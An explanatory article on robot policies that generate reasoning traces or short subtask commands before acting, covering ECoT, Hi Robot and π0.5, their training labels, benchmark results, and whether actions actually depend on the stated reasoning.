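# Chain-of-thought and subtask prediction before action in robot policies

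## How robot policies choose actions and where reasoning can enter

A robot policy is a learned function that maps a robot's observations and an instruction to the robot's next actions. For a robot arm, the observations are usually one or more camera images, often with the arm's joint angles, and the instruction is a short sentence such as "put the carrot on the plate". Many policies produce a movement directly from these inputs. Others first generate text, such as a plan, the current step, or the positions of objects in the image. Developers hope that the text helps the robot handle objects and instructions unlike any in its training data, and that people can read it to diagnose a failure or edit it to change the robot's behavior. How well this works depends on how the text affects the movement, and therefore on how the policy produces movements.

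### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person operates the robot remotely (teleoperation), typically with a handheld controller, while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the policy until it outputs the person's command for each recorded image and instruction, a method called behavioral cloning. The data are slow to gather. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, reports that workers at Google spent 17 months with 13 robots to record about 130,000 demonstrations. Even that many recordings cover only a fraction of what a kitchen might contain, and they don't teach a policy that bananas are food and sponges are not.

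A vision-language model (VLM), a neural network trained on images and text that answers in text, can supply such knowledge. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a widely used open model of the same name, describes the usual VLM design. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a projector converts them into the format a language model uses for words, and the language model processes them with the prompt to predict the next piece of text. To make a vision-language-action model (VLA), researchers continue training a VLM on robot demonstrations until it can respond to a question about what the robot should do by outputting a movement. OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 recorded demonstrations and a language model with 7 billion parameters. Most current VLAs start from smaller VLMs, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026).

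### Action tokens and action heads

A language model outputs tokens, the word fragments and symbols of a fixed vocabulary, so one way to have it control a robot is to turn movements into tokens. In OpenVLA, a movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so that a few extreme movements don't widen the bins. If those percentiles for sideways motion were minus and plus 3 centimeters, each bin would span about a quarter of a millimeter. The bins replace the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary.

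At run time the policy generates seven such tokens autoregressively, meaning one after another, each conditioned on those before it. Software converts them back into numbers, the arm moves a little, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. OpenVLA runs about six cycles per second on a single high-end consumer graphics card. A policy's control frequency is the number of new actions it produces per second, and every extra token generated before the action lowers it.

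The alternative is an action head, a component that outputs continuous numbers, usually for many time steps at once. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, joined a 300-million-parameter network, the "action expert", to a 3-billion-parameter VLM. It outputs an action chunk, in this case 50 consecutive future actions, by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators. In training, the developers blend a demonstrated chunk with random noise in some proportion τ, where τ = 0 means pure noise and τ = 1 the clean chunk. The network v learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the chunk. At run time it starts from pure noise and takes ten steps of size δ = 0.1, each of the form

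A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

where A is the chunk in progress and o the observation, including the instruction. This gives control at up to 50 Hz, which makes delicate work such as folding laundry feasible. The repeated passes add delay, as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out, though Black and colleagues limit the cost by having the VLM process the images once per chunk and storing the intermediate results for all ten steps.

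When a token-based VLA reasons before acting, it generates a reasoning trace (text or coordinates) and then the action tokens, all in one sequence. An action head is outside that sequence, so the trace can reach it only through the head's connections to the VLM's internal activations.

### Generating text before acting

The idea comes from language models, which solve many problems more reliably if they first generate the intermediate steps. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) give the usual intuition that each step is easier to predict than the whole answer. They also cite theoretical work showing that a transformer of fixed size (the standard architecture of language models) cannot solve some arithmetic and dynamic-programming problems without intermediate steps, but can if it writes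 out enough of them. This theory concerns operations on abstract symbols, and Chen and colleagues caution that it leaves common-sense problems unexplained. Working out which object on a table is edible is a common-sense problem. Chatbot users can prompt for the steps, but prompting alone rarely gets useful reasoning out of a VLA, so developers train on demonstrations to which other AI models have added reasoning traces.

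Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term VLA in *RT-2*. They also briefly fine-tuned one version of their model to insert a "Plan" between instruction and action. Given "I'm hungry", the model produced the plan "pick rxbar chocolate" and then action tokens. They reported the results qualitatively, as initial evidence that one model could both plan and act.

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents ECoT, a method of training a VLA to write out plans, objects and motions before each action. One of the tests used the instruction "put the edible object in the bowl". As a hypothetical example, the table could hold a banana, a sponge and a bowl.

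A direct policy takes in the image and the sentence and outputs seven action tokens, which move the gripper slightly toward one of the objects. If the network identifies the banana as the edible object, it does so in its internal vectors, and an observer can infer this only from the arm's movement.

A policy with a full trace might first generate something like this:

- Task: put the banana in the bowl.
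- Plan: move to the banana, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it.
- Subtask: move to the banana.
- Move: left and down.
- Gripper: pixel (112, 87).
- Objects: banana, box from (60, 120) to (95, 140); and so on for the sponge and the bowl.

The policy outputs the seven action tokens only after this reasoning trace. Such a trace is an *embodied* chain of thought because part of it refers to the robot's gripper and the scene in front of the camera.

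A third kind of policy generates only a short subtask, such as "pick up the banana", before an action chunk, and some seconds later generates the next subtask, "put the banana in the bowl". The model in *π∗0.6* (2025) does this, generating subtasks less often than action chunks, which reduces the delay. The subtask specifies which object the arm should go to but not where it is, so the action head still has to locate the banana in the image.

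### How an action can bypass the text

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write a reasoning policy as a product of two probabilities:

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) π(z | o)

Here o is the observation and instruction, z is the reasoning trace, and a is the action. The right-hand factor is the probability of generating z given o, and the left-hand factor is the probability of then taking a given both o and z. A direct policy has no z, so it is just π(a | o).

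Because π(a | z, o) conditions on the camera image in o as well as the reasoning trace z, information can reach the action either through the trace or directly from the image. Removing the image, which would leave π(a | z), would force every movement to follow from the trace, but text such as "move left and down" does not specify a movement to the millimeter, so in practice designers keep the image. If the image and instruction are enough to predict the demonstrator's actions, the policy can then reach a low training error while making little use of the trace. It may generate "pick up the banana" and reach for the banana, with both outputs coming separately from the same image.

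A reasoning trace may still be useful even if the policy does not use it to choose an action. Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose the action, and note that a trace can be functional without being faithful.

### Three questions under one word

"Faithful" has several meanings, and the evidence on reasoning robots is hard to follow unless we distinguish them. Suppose again that the trace contains "pick up the banana".

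Plan-outcome agreement is whether the robot's movements achieve what its stated plan describes, such as whether the arm picks up the banana when the plan says it will. Causal dependence is whether changing the trace changes the action in the corresponding way. For example, if someone replaced "banana" with "sponge" in the trace and left the image alone, would the arm go to the sponge? Grounding is whether the statements in the trace are true of the scene, such as whether the object in the bounding box labeled "banana" is a banana.

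Any of these can hold while another fails. If the arm picks up the banana as planned and does so again after the edit, the plan and outcome agreed on the first run, but the action did not depend on the word. If the arm moves to the sponge after the edit but closes its fingers too early, the text affected the motion even though the plan failed.

In recorded cases, a robot policy's text has misidentified an object, and its movement has failed to match its text, each without the other. When Zawalski and colleagues asked a robot to pick up a screwdriver, its reasoning trace labeled a hammer as the screwdriver, and the arm moved toward the hammer, so the movement matched the text but the grounding was wrong. Foutter and colleagues describe the reverse in a driving model. Its reasoning text identified a cyclist in the road and included a plan to slow down, but the path it produced had the car speeding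 up.

Watching a robot and reading its trace can show whether agreement and grounding hold, but not whether the action causally depends on the trace. In the hammer case, one visual mistake could have produced both the wrong label and the wrong reach without the label affecting the reach, and the trace would look just as informative. Zawalski and colleagues concede that a model could state a plan and deviate from it, though they found traces and actions to be strongly correlated in practice. That correlation would be expected with or without dependence. Foutter and colleagues make the point formally. Consistency between trace and action is necessary but not sufficient for what they call mechanistic faithfulness, which they define by interventions on the trace.

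### The test beds

Four datasets and benchmarks recur in this research.

*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of real recordings made with the WidowX 250, a low-cost robot arm. It contains 50,365 human demonstrations recorded at 5 Hz and 9,731 attempts by a scripted pick-and-place program. The recordings cover 13 skills in 24 environments, many of them toy kitchens. Every 50 recordings, the collectors moved the cameras, swapped the objects and shifted the workspace. They also performed many different tasks in each scene, so that a policy has to use the instruction rather than infer the task from the picture. Researchers train policies on these data and test them on a physical WidowX, varying, for example, the spatial relation in the instruction or the objects on the table. An object or camera view unlike the training data is called "out-of-distribution". Each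 laboratory sets up its own scenes, so success rates from different papers are only loosely comparable.

*MemoryVLA* (2025) describes LIBERO as a simulation with a Franka arm, 130 tasks and 50 demonstrations per task. *LIBERO* (2023) divides the tasks into suites. Spatial keeps the objects the same and changes where the target bowl sits relative to them, Object changes which item the robot must move, and Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and changes what the robot must do. The other 100 tasks mix these kinds of variation, and researchers usually split them into LIBERO-90 and the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long. The standard suites now leave little room for improvement. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% success for a single model over 2,000 trials.

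Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, showed that such scores can fall sharply when the tasks are varied. They built a benchmark of 10,030 tasks at five levels of difficulty by changing the object layout, camera viewpoint, arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and image noise in the LIBERO tasks. The π0 model's score fell from 94.2% to 15.8% under changed camera viewpoints and to 6.6% under changed starting poses. The best of the ten models they tested without training on the variations reached 69.6% overall. By October 2026, the model in *RoboSeed* had reached 80.03%, also without such training.

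Rewording the instruction reduced success comparatively little, and Fei and colleagues investigated why. When they gave one strong policy, OpenVLA-OFT, a blank instruction, its success hardly changed on the Object suite and fell sharply only on the Long suite. When they replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction, success fell almost to zero because the policy tended to keep fetching the soup. These were direct policies, which produce no reasoning trace. But a trace is more text entering the same kind of network, so a policy that can ignore its instruction could also ignore its own plan.

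*VLABench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), also a simulation, varies how much a robot has to infer across 100 categories of task and more than 2,000 objects. Some tasks require common knowledge, such as which flower is the national flower of the Netherlands. Others bury the request in conversation or require several skills in sequence. "Unseen" objects belong to different categories from those in training, so a policy trained on apples and bananas is tested on kiwis and mangos. Besides the success rate, *VLABench* reports a progress score, in which choosing the right objects and containers counts for a fifth and completing the sub-steps counts for the rest. A robot that chooses the right object but fails to grasp it therefore gets some credit, whereas the success rate would record only a failure.

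## Embodied chain-of-thought: writing out plans, objects and motions before each action

The banana trace's layout of plan, subtask, direction of motion and pixel coordinates comes from ECoT, which Zawalski and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2024. ECoT extends the one-line plan that Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 to generate before its action tokens, which took only a few hundred extra training steps.

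A one-line plan leaves out where things are, and a language model can generate it from the instruction without using the image. Zawalski and colleagues therefore wanted a trace that also includes positions and directions. On their project page, they say the planning fields encourage the model to "think carefully" and the visual fields get it to "look carefully". The rest of the policy is OpenVLA.

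### The six fields

TASK restates the instruction. This is little more than copying for "put the mushroom in the metal pot", but for "put the edible object in the bowl" the model has to replace the description with the name of something on the table, which takes general knowledge and a correct reading of the image.

PLAN lists the steps of the whole task. It depends much more on the instruction than on the current image, and it should stay roughly the same throughout.

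SUBTASK is the current step, with a brief reason. The policy has only the current image, so it must infer its progress from that, for instance whether the gripper is holding the mushroom or is just in front of it. If it gets this wrong, the arm may move to the pot with an empty gripper.

MOVE is a short phrase such as "move left" or "move down, close gripper", again with a reason. To produce the right phrase, the model has to relate the positions of things in the image to the directions the arm can move. MOVE is the field closest in content to the action tokens.

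GRIPPER gives the pixel position of the robot's gripper, and OBJECTS gives the name and bounding box of each object in the scene. The policy can't determine either from the instruction alone, and a person can check both against the image.

Every field conditions on the ones before it. If z₁ to z₆ are the fields in the order of generation, the factor π(z | o) for the trace splits into six, and the policy becomes

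π(a, z | o) = π(z₁ | o) · π(z₂ | o, z₁) · … · π(z₆ | o, z₁, …, z₅) · π(a | o, z₁, …, z₆)

Training raises the probability of every text and action token in this sequence. Since the action is only seven tokens, most of the tokens the model learns to predict are text. An error can also spread, because a wrong object name in an early field becomes part of the input for every later field and for the action.

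Suppose the instruction is "put the mushroom in the metal pot" and the gripper has just closed on the mushroom. An invented trace for that moment could be:

- TASK: Put the mushroom in the metal pot.
- PLAN: Move to the mushroom. Grasp the mushroom. Move it over the pot. Release it.
- SUBTASK: Move the mushroom over the pot. The gripper has closed on the mushroom, and the pot is still some way to the left.
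- MOVE: Move left and up. The mushroom has to clear the rim of the pot.
- GRIPPER: (141, 92).
- OBJECTS: mushroom, from (130, 90) to (152, 110); metal pot, from (48, 96) to (104, 150); spoon, from (160, 150) to (205, 165).

The policy then outputs seven action tokens, which might move the gripper a centimeter left and half a centimeter up, with no rotation and the fingers closed. Then the camera takes a new picture and the policy starts again from TASK. Generating all this text for every small movement is slow, and several groups have since found ways to reuse or skip parts of it.

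### Labeling 2.5 million steps

The recordings in BridgeData V2 contain no plans or bounding boxes, so Zawalski and colleagues added them with a pipeline they built from models that other groups had trained.

A Prismatic VLM, from the same open model family that OpenVLA uses, first writes a description of the scene. The pipeline joins this description to the task instruction and passes both, with the image, to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around the things a text mentions. Grounding DINO gives each detection one score for the box and another for how well the box matches the phrase. The pipeline keeps a detection if its box score exceeds 0.3 and its match score exceeds 0.2. These thresholds are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so they keep faint or half-hidden objects but also let in some wrong boxes.

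A program generates the MOVE labels without a neural network. It compares the arm's recorded position with its position a few steps later, less than a second at BridgeData's 5 Hz, and picks the matching phrase from a set of templates. There are 729 (3^6) templates because the program sorts each of six components of the movement (forward or backward, left or right, up or down, tilt, rotation, and gripper opening or closing) into one of three values: one direction, the other direction, or no appreciable change. For example, "Move left and up" is the template for movement in two components and no appreciable change in the other four.

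The gripper's pixel position takes more work. The recordings include the gripper's position in space but not where it appears in the image, and converting one into the other requires knowing the camera's position, angle and lens. BridgeData's collectors kept moving the cameras. So the pipeline first finds the gripper in the images with OWLv2, a detector that takes text queries, and SAM, a model that outlines objects. It then looks for the camera matrix P that best satisfies

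s · (u, v, 1) = P · (X, Y, Z, 1)

where (u, v) is the detected pixel, (X, Y, Z) the recorded position in space, and s a scale factor. P has three rows and four columns, with eleven free numbers because its overall scale doesn't matter. Each detection supplies two equations, so six good detections would be enough, and a typical recording has dozens of frames. Some of the detections will be wrong. The pipeline uses a robust fitting method that tries many small random samples and keeps the matrix with which most detections agree. Once it has P, it can compute the gripper's pixel for every frame, including those in which the detector failed or an object hid the gripper.

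In the last step, one of Google's Gemini language models receives the instruction, the scene description and the list of MOVE phrases for each recording as text. It writes a plan, assigns a subtask to every step, and briefly explains the subtask and the movement.

The whole process took seven days and covered more than 2.5 million transitions (single steps, each with an observation and the action that followed). Other laboratories can download the Bridge labels and the trained models from Hugging Face's *Embodied Chain of Thought* page to test ECoT on their own robots.

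### Reasons written after the fact

Gemini generates an explanation of why the arm should move left after receiving a record that it did. Nobody asked the person at the controller for a reason. If that person went left to avoid a cable, or out of habit, Gemini would still produce a sensible sentence about the pot. The explanations in the training data are therefore plausible rationalizations of movements that had already happened.

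The program computes the MOVE labels from the same recorded motion that supplies the target actions, so the labels and actions are almost guaranteed to agree in the training data. Agreement alone therefore does not show that the robot follows its own text, because a policy could reproduce it even if its actions did not depend on its words.

In *R^3*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether training on reasons of this kind hurts performance. A robot pushes eight blocks around a table to form patterns such as a line or a V. A VLM with 4 billion parameters generates free-form reasoning and a short instruction ("move the red block left"), and a separate policy, which stays fixed, carries out the instruction. Gemini 3 Flash stood in for the human expert and gave the instructions for the training recordings. One version of the data contained the reasons Gemini produced while choosing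 each instruction. In the other, Gemini wrote reasons for the finished recordings, as in ECoT.

The two versions had nearly the same average success rate across the 14 tasks, with 1,024 attempts per task: 35.4% with reasons from the time of the decision and 34.1% with reasons added later. The largest gap, 34.8% against 24.6%, was on a task absent from the training data. Wu and colleagues had expected the original reasons to be better, and they note that their test may have missed the difference because Gemini was explaining its own choices. ECoT's labels mostly explain human movements, which ought to be harder, and the experiment did not test that case.

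A more immediate weakness of ECoT is that Gemini wrote the labels without receiving the images. Sun, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA-X*, show a frame in which the robot has already begun to grasp a pot cover while the ECoT label for the subtask is still "Move to silver pot cover". They blame the text-only input. Their own pipeline cuts the same recordings into segments wherever the gripper opens or closes or the arm begins a different kind of movement, then gives Gemini the images of each segment along with the task. Labeling single frames with images had also worked poorly because one frame contained too little context.

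When Sun and colleagues cut the recordings only at changes in the gripper's state, the trained policy's success rate on a subset of their real-robot tests fell by 30 to 50 percentage points, depending on the type of task. The tests were small, with ten attempts per instruction, but a drop that large suggests that changing the subtask label at the right moment matters a good deal.

### The main comparison

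Zawalski and colleagues tested ECoT on a physical WidowX arm with 14 tasks. Some were ordinary, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Others involved spatial relations ("put the rightmost object on the middle object"), objects absent from the training data (a watermelon, a measuring tape) or working out what an object is for ("put the object used for drinking on the towel"). They ran 314 trials of each approach, and tested with both a camera view like those in the training data and an unfamiliar one. The most informative baseline is the same model trained on the same recordings without any reasoning. Another baseline generated only the plan-like text, without the motions, positions and boxes.

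| Policy | Familiar view | Unfamiliar view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (OpenVLA) | 44% | 30% | 37% |
| Plan-only reasoning | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Full ECoT trace | 66% | 64% | 65% |

The reported 28% increase in absolute success rate is the average of ECoT's two gains over OpenVLA, 22 and 34 percentage points. ECoT succeeded about three quarters more often than OpenVLA, which had a 37% success rate.

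With 314 trials, chance typically shifts a success rate by about 3 points, so it can't explain a 28-point gap. Plan-only reasoning accounts for 11 of those points and the grounded fields for the other 17. In the familiar view, planning added four points, too few to distinguish from chance.

From the unfamiliar camera view, OpenVLA, which predicts actions directly, lost 14 points, while ECoT lost two and the plan-only policy lost none. ECoT's pixel coordinates tie its trace to the image from any camera angle, but the plan-only policy was just as stable without them. Some other effect of training on text, or of generating it, must therefore account for at least part of the robustness.

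The value of the grounded fields also seems to depend on the setting. In the block-pushing simulation, Wu and colleagues added ECoT-style fields to their free-form reasoning, using exact gripper and block positions from the simulator. Average success fell slightly, from 35.4% to 33.6% with the original reasons and from 34.1% to 32.6% with those written later. Because the positions were exact, noisy labels can't be the cause. Wu and colleagues think their tasks depend more on tracking progress and recovering from failed pushes than on locating things. Their VLM also only outputs an instruction, which a separate policy carries out by finding the block and pushing it. ECoT's network has to produce the movement itself, and coordinates are more directly useful for that.

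### Tests by other groups, and tasks where ECoT did worse

Two later papers compared ECoT with OpenVLA on a real WidowX and came to opposite results.

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared ECoT with OpenVLA on a different set of 12 task types. Three of its authors had also worked on ECoT. ECoT succeeded in 77.5% of trials and OpenVLA in 50.5%, a 27-point gap that is nearly the same as the original one. The gap was widest on tasks with confusing or unusual objects. When everything on the table was green and the robot had to pick out the broccoli, spoon or cube, ECoT succeeded in 83.3% of trials and OpenVLA in 16.7%. With a watermelon, ECoT succeeded in 66.7% and OpenVLA in none.

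ECoT did worse than OpenVLA on one task type, putting a green or pink spoon on a plate or towel, where it scored 75% against 87.5%. Those percentages fit six and seven successes in eight attempts, a difference of one trial. The two policies tied at 91.7% on putting a banana or tomato in the left or right bowl. Spatial instructions were one of ECoT's strengths in the 2024 tests, but here OpenVLA's score left little room for improvement.

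The results in *EMMA-X* are much less favorable. Sun and colleagues ran 12 tasks with ten attempts each, and ECoT succeeded in 15% of them, against 33% for OpenVLA and 57.5% for their own policy. ECoT did worse than OpenVLA on eight of the tasks:

| Task | OpenVLA | ECoT |
|---|---|---|
| Put the blue cube on the plate | 90% | 10% |
| Put the blue cube on the right plate | 60% | 20% |
| Pick up any object that is a kind of vegetable | 30% | 0% |
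| Open the microwave | 30% | 0% |
| Put the blue cube on the left plate | 20% | 0% |
| Close the microwave | 60% | 40% |
| Wipe the stove with a towel | 50% | 30% |
| Put the banana in the pot | 50% | 40% |

It succeeded one more time on each of three tasks: placing half a carrot in a pot, placing half a lemon in a pan, and putting the edible object on a towel.

The microwave tasks were meant to be familiar, so unusual objects can't explain all of this. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to noisy training labels. Part of the gap may also come from a difference in training recordings. Their OpenVLA baseline was the general model, trained on recordings from many kinds of robot, while the original ECoT comparison trained its policies on the same recordings. When Sun and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on the Bridge recordings alone, it got worse, and its success on the vegetable instruction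 fell from 30% to zero. A policy can evidently lose flexibility by specializing in Bridge, with or without a reasoning trace. Sun and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, just as ECoT's developers had promoted their own.

ECoT performs much better in the comparisons with matched training data, which better isolate the effect of reasoning. But the *EMMA-X* trials show that it doesn't always outperform the publicly available, general-purpose OpenVLA. Neither result establishes how well ECoT would work in a third laboratory.

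### Other robots, a simulator, and a fixed form

The reasoning labels cover only the WidowX. To test whether the reasoning would transfer to other robots, Zawalski and colleagues took an OpenVLA model already trained on many types of robot and fine-tuned it on the ECoT data. Given images of other robots, the model generated reasoning for them too. It could also output the pixel positions of their grippers, which look quite different from the WidowX's.

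This is encouraging for anyone who can't label every dataset, but it is evidence about the text, and correct reasoning is of little use if it doesn't improve the robot's actions. In SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates common real-robot tests, Zawalski and colleagues found that the reasoning did not improve success rates. The large gains have been found only on the physical WidowX.

ECoT generates every field of its trace in the same order for every image, even when the arm is halfway through an easy lift. Zawalski and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a policy could select only the reasoning steps a situation calls for. The free-form traces in *R^3* have some of that flexibility, since the trained model generally generates more text on harder tasks. In *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later used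 a much larger dataset to test ECoT's fields one by one and examine the effect of label noise.

The success rates do not show whether the policy follows its stated plan, and the developers warned that it could deviate from it. Training the network to locate objects and name subtasks could have raised success rates by improving its internal representation of the scene, even if the policy ignored the text it wrote. ECoT lets a person edit the trace during a task, which makes it possible to test whether the text affects the robot's actions.

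These results all come from a 2024 policy, and stronger policies have since appeared. In the 2026 comparison, Chen and colleagues split the work between two networks. A VLM generates a reason and then a command, which can be a subtask, a motion ("move left and close the gripper") or a location ("grasp the object at" a given pixel). A separate VLA, trained on nearly 2 million such synthetic commands, follows the command for five steps before the VLM issues the next one. One version of this system reached 84.6% on the tasks where ECoT had 77.5%, and another, built on the newer π0.5 model, reached 83.7%. With about a hundred trials per policy, leads of six or seven points could be due to chance.

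Removing the reasoning hurt performance more, lowering the OpenVLA-based version from 84.6% to 66.7% even though the VLM could still choose among all the kinds of command. In a separate test, a person picked the commands instead of the VLM, changing them at most once every two seconds. The low-level policy then succeeded in nearly every trial, which suggests that these robots' remaining failures come more from the choice of command than from the control of the arm.

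## Hi Robot and π0.5: policies that give themselves short language commands

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, built robots around a similar division of labor a year before Chen and colleagues split the work between two networks, but with much less text. Its systems are hierarchical VLAs, in which a high-level step outputs a short command such as "pick up the plate" and a low-level step turns it into motion. The low-level step receives no plan, reasons or pixel coordinates with the command. The company published two versions in early 2025. Hi Robot uses a separate network for each step, and π0.5 uses one network for both.

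### From a request to a command

The π0 policy can carry out short instructions like "pick up the cup". Its demonstrations don't prepare it for someone who wants a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes and a second one with ham for a friend. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, therefore put a second VLM in front of π0. It receives the camera images and the whole request and outputs a command. π0 then receives the images, the joint positions and the command, and outputs an action chunk. If I stands for the images, q for the joint positions, ℓ for the request, ℓ̂ for the command and A for the chunk, the two steps are

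p_high(ℓ̂ | I, ℓ), followed by p_low(A | I, q, ℓ̂)

The request ℓ does not appear in the second step. If a user mentions a pickle allergy, π0 never receives that sentence, so the sandwich stays free of pickles only if the high-level VLM never outputs "pick up the pickles".

Both networks start from the same 3-billion-parameter VLM, but they run at different rates. π0 keeps producing action chunks, while the high-level VLM generates a new command once a second, or immediately if the user says something. Shi and colleagues considered having the system detect when the robot had finished a command, but found that a simple timer worked well. The skills in their training data generally last one to three seconds, so the VLM often repeats a command before changing it.

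A user can interrupt the robot by typing or speaking, and speech recognition turns speech into text. The VLM processes the text together with the current images, which show what the gripper is holding. In Shi and colleagues' test, a robot clearing a table had picked up a bowl when the user said "that's not trash", and the robot put the bowl back down. A language model without images could not tell what "that" was. The VLM can also generate a spoken reply, which software plays to the user and removes from the command before π0 receives it. After an interjection such as "leave it alone", the user can signal that the robot may return to its previous command.

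The user talks to the high-level VLM rather than editing the command, so a correction works only if the VLM interprets it correctly. In RT-H, a 2024 system from Google, people instead replace the robot's short motion phrases directly.

### Inventing the user's side of the conversation

Shi and colleagues cut teleoperated recordings into short skills and labeled each one, for example "pick up one piece of lettuce". They also extracted small movements such as "move the right arm to the left" from the recorded actions, much as ECoT's pipeline does for its MOVE field. This produced pairs of images and commands but no user requests, because robot demonstrations contain no conversations.

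To fill the gap, Hi Robot gave a large VLM the images, the current skill label and the earlier labels from the same recording, and asked it to write something a user might have said that would lead to that skill. For "pick up KitKat", the VLM could write "Can you get me something sweet?" The prompts covered several kinds of exchange, including prohibitions, corrections in the middle of a task and constraints such as dietary needs. In one generated exchange, the user is lactose intolerant and the robot promises to leave out the cheese. The earlier labels let the VLM write requests that made sense partway through a task, such as when a sandwich was half made.

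ECoT trained the policy to generate reasons that were invented after the fact, whereas most of the invented text in Hi Robot is input. The command the VLM learns to output comes from a label of what the robot actually did, so an implausible invented request may teach the VLM a poor association but won't add impossible commands to the training data.

Shi and colleagues trained a separate high-level VLM for each kind of task, although they expect that a single one could learn them all.

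### What better commands achieved

The Hi Robot paper tests the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries from a shelf, with 20 trials per task for each method. Many requests conflicted with what the robot had learned to do. In the training data for table clearing, for instance, the robot always removed everything, but a test request might be to remove only the trash or only "yellowish" things.

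A person who didn't know which method was running scored each trial in two ways. Instruction accuracy is the share of commands that fit both the request and the scene. Task progress is the share of objects that ended up where they should. For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran π0 on the request alone, with GPT-4o (a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI) choosing the commands, and with a human expert typing them. Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) gives the scores:

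| Source of commands | Instruction accuracy, average | Progress: table | Progress: sandwich | Progress: groceries | Progress, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0 alone) | 36% | 61% | 42% | 28% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 63% | 56% | 72% | 64% |
| Hi Robot | 76% | 77% | 80% | 85% | 81% |
| Human expert | 100% | 82% | 92% | 93% | 89% |

The last three rows use the same low-level policy, so the differences in progress between them come from the commands. This is evidence that the robot's actions causally depend on the commands, at least in the coarse sense that different words lead the arm to different objects. The dependence is not complete, since the robot made 56% progress on the sandwich task even though only 13% of GPT-4o's commands were correct. Some wrong commands may have been harmless, but π0 probably also fell back on its usual sandwich-making routine, which it could follow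 from the images.

About a quarter of Hi Robot's commands were wrong, but its average progress was only eight points below the human expert's. A wrong command can be harmless if the next one replaces it a second later, before the arm has done much. Shi and colleagues describe the low-level policy as nearly flawless under human commands. That overstates its performance on table clearing, where it reached 82%.

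GPT-4o sometimes called every object a plate or a spoon. It also told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was already holding one, and once produced the command "pick up bermuda triangle". It made these errors even though Shi and colleagues had given it suitable phrases to choose from, in a list of the most common skill labels. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a current general-purpose model would do.

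Two further versions help to explain Hi Robot's advantage. In the first, the high-level VLM was trained without the invented conversations. It produced commands that suited the image but ignored the user's constraints, so the robot put pickles in the sandwich even though the user had forbidden them. In the second, Shi and colleagues removed the high-level step and trained π0 itself on the invented requests. This policy often went back to clearing the whole table, which shows that training on complicated requests was not enough without a command at run time. But this version of π0 never learned to *generate* commands, so the test doesn't show whether learning to generate them would have helped even if the robot then acted without them.

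### One network for both steps

The π0.5 experiments tested exactly that. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, set out to have wheeled, two-armed robots clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Their model first generates a subtask and then an action chunk:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

Here o stands for the images and the robot's own position, and the user's instruction is written separately as ℓ. The equation has the same form as the one for a full reasoning trace, with the short subtask ℓ̂ in place of z, except that the action no longer depends directly on the instruction. In π0.5, "clean the bedroom" can therefore influence the arm only through a subtask such as "pick up the pillow". The action can still bypass the subtask text by relying on the images, but not by relying on the instruction.

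At run time, the network generates the subtask one token at a time, and the low-level step uses it in place of the instruction. An action expert like π0's turns the subtask into a chunk of 50 actions, which covers one second of movement according to *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of the model. The high-level step uses four cameras, and the low-level step uses all but the backward-facing one. The network generates subtasks less often than chunks.

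As a hypothetical example, suppose the instruction is to put the things on the counter away. A spatula is lying there, above a closed drawer. The subtasks might be:

- "pick up the spatula", while both grippers are empty;
- "open the drawer", once one gripper is holding the spatula;
- "put the spatula in the drawer", once the drawer is open;
- "close the drawer", once the spatula is inside.

Opening the drawer may take several chunks, in which the free arm reaches for the handle, grips it and pulls. The subtask stays the same until the network, given new images, generates a different phrase.

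π0.5 has to work out its progress from those images, because its input includes no record of earlier subtasks. Once the drawer is closed, the kitchen looks much as it did at the start, except that the spatula is gone. If a ladle is still on the counter, opening the drawer again makes sense. If the counter is empty, it doesn't. Black and colleagues report that the model was sometimes distracted at this point, and closed and opened a drawer several times while putting things away.

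### Where the subtask labels come from

People labeled the subtasks by hand in every robot recording with several steps. The network learned to predict these labels from the images and the overall instruction, and to predict the actions from the labels. Black and colleagues also drew boxes around the relevant objects, and the network learned to predict these boxes before the subtask, so the training includes something similar to ECoT's OBJECTS field.

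A second set of labels came from coaching. Once the low-level step worked, expert users controlled the robot in real time with words alone, choosing each subtask in turn until the job was done. Unlike ECoT's reasons, these phrases caused the robot's movements. The users could also see immediately whether the robot could carry out each one. Coaching supplied only about 11% of the high-level examples for the mobile robots.

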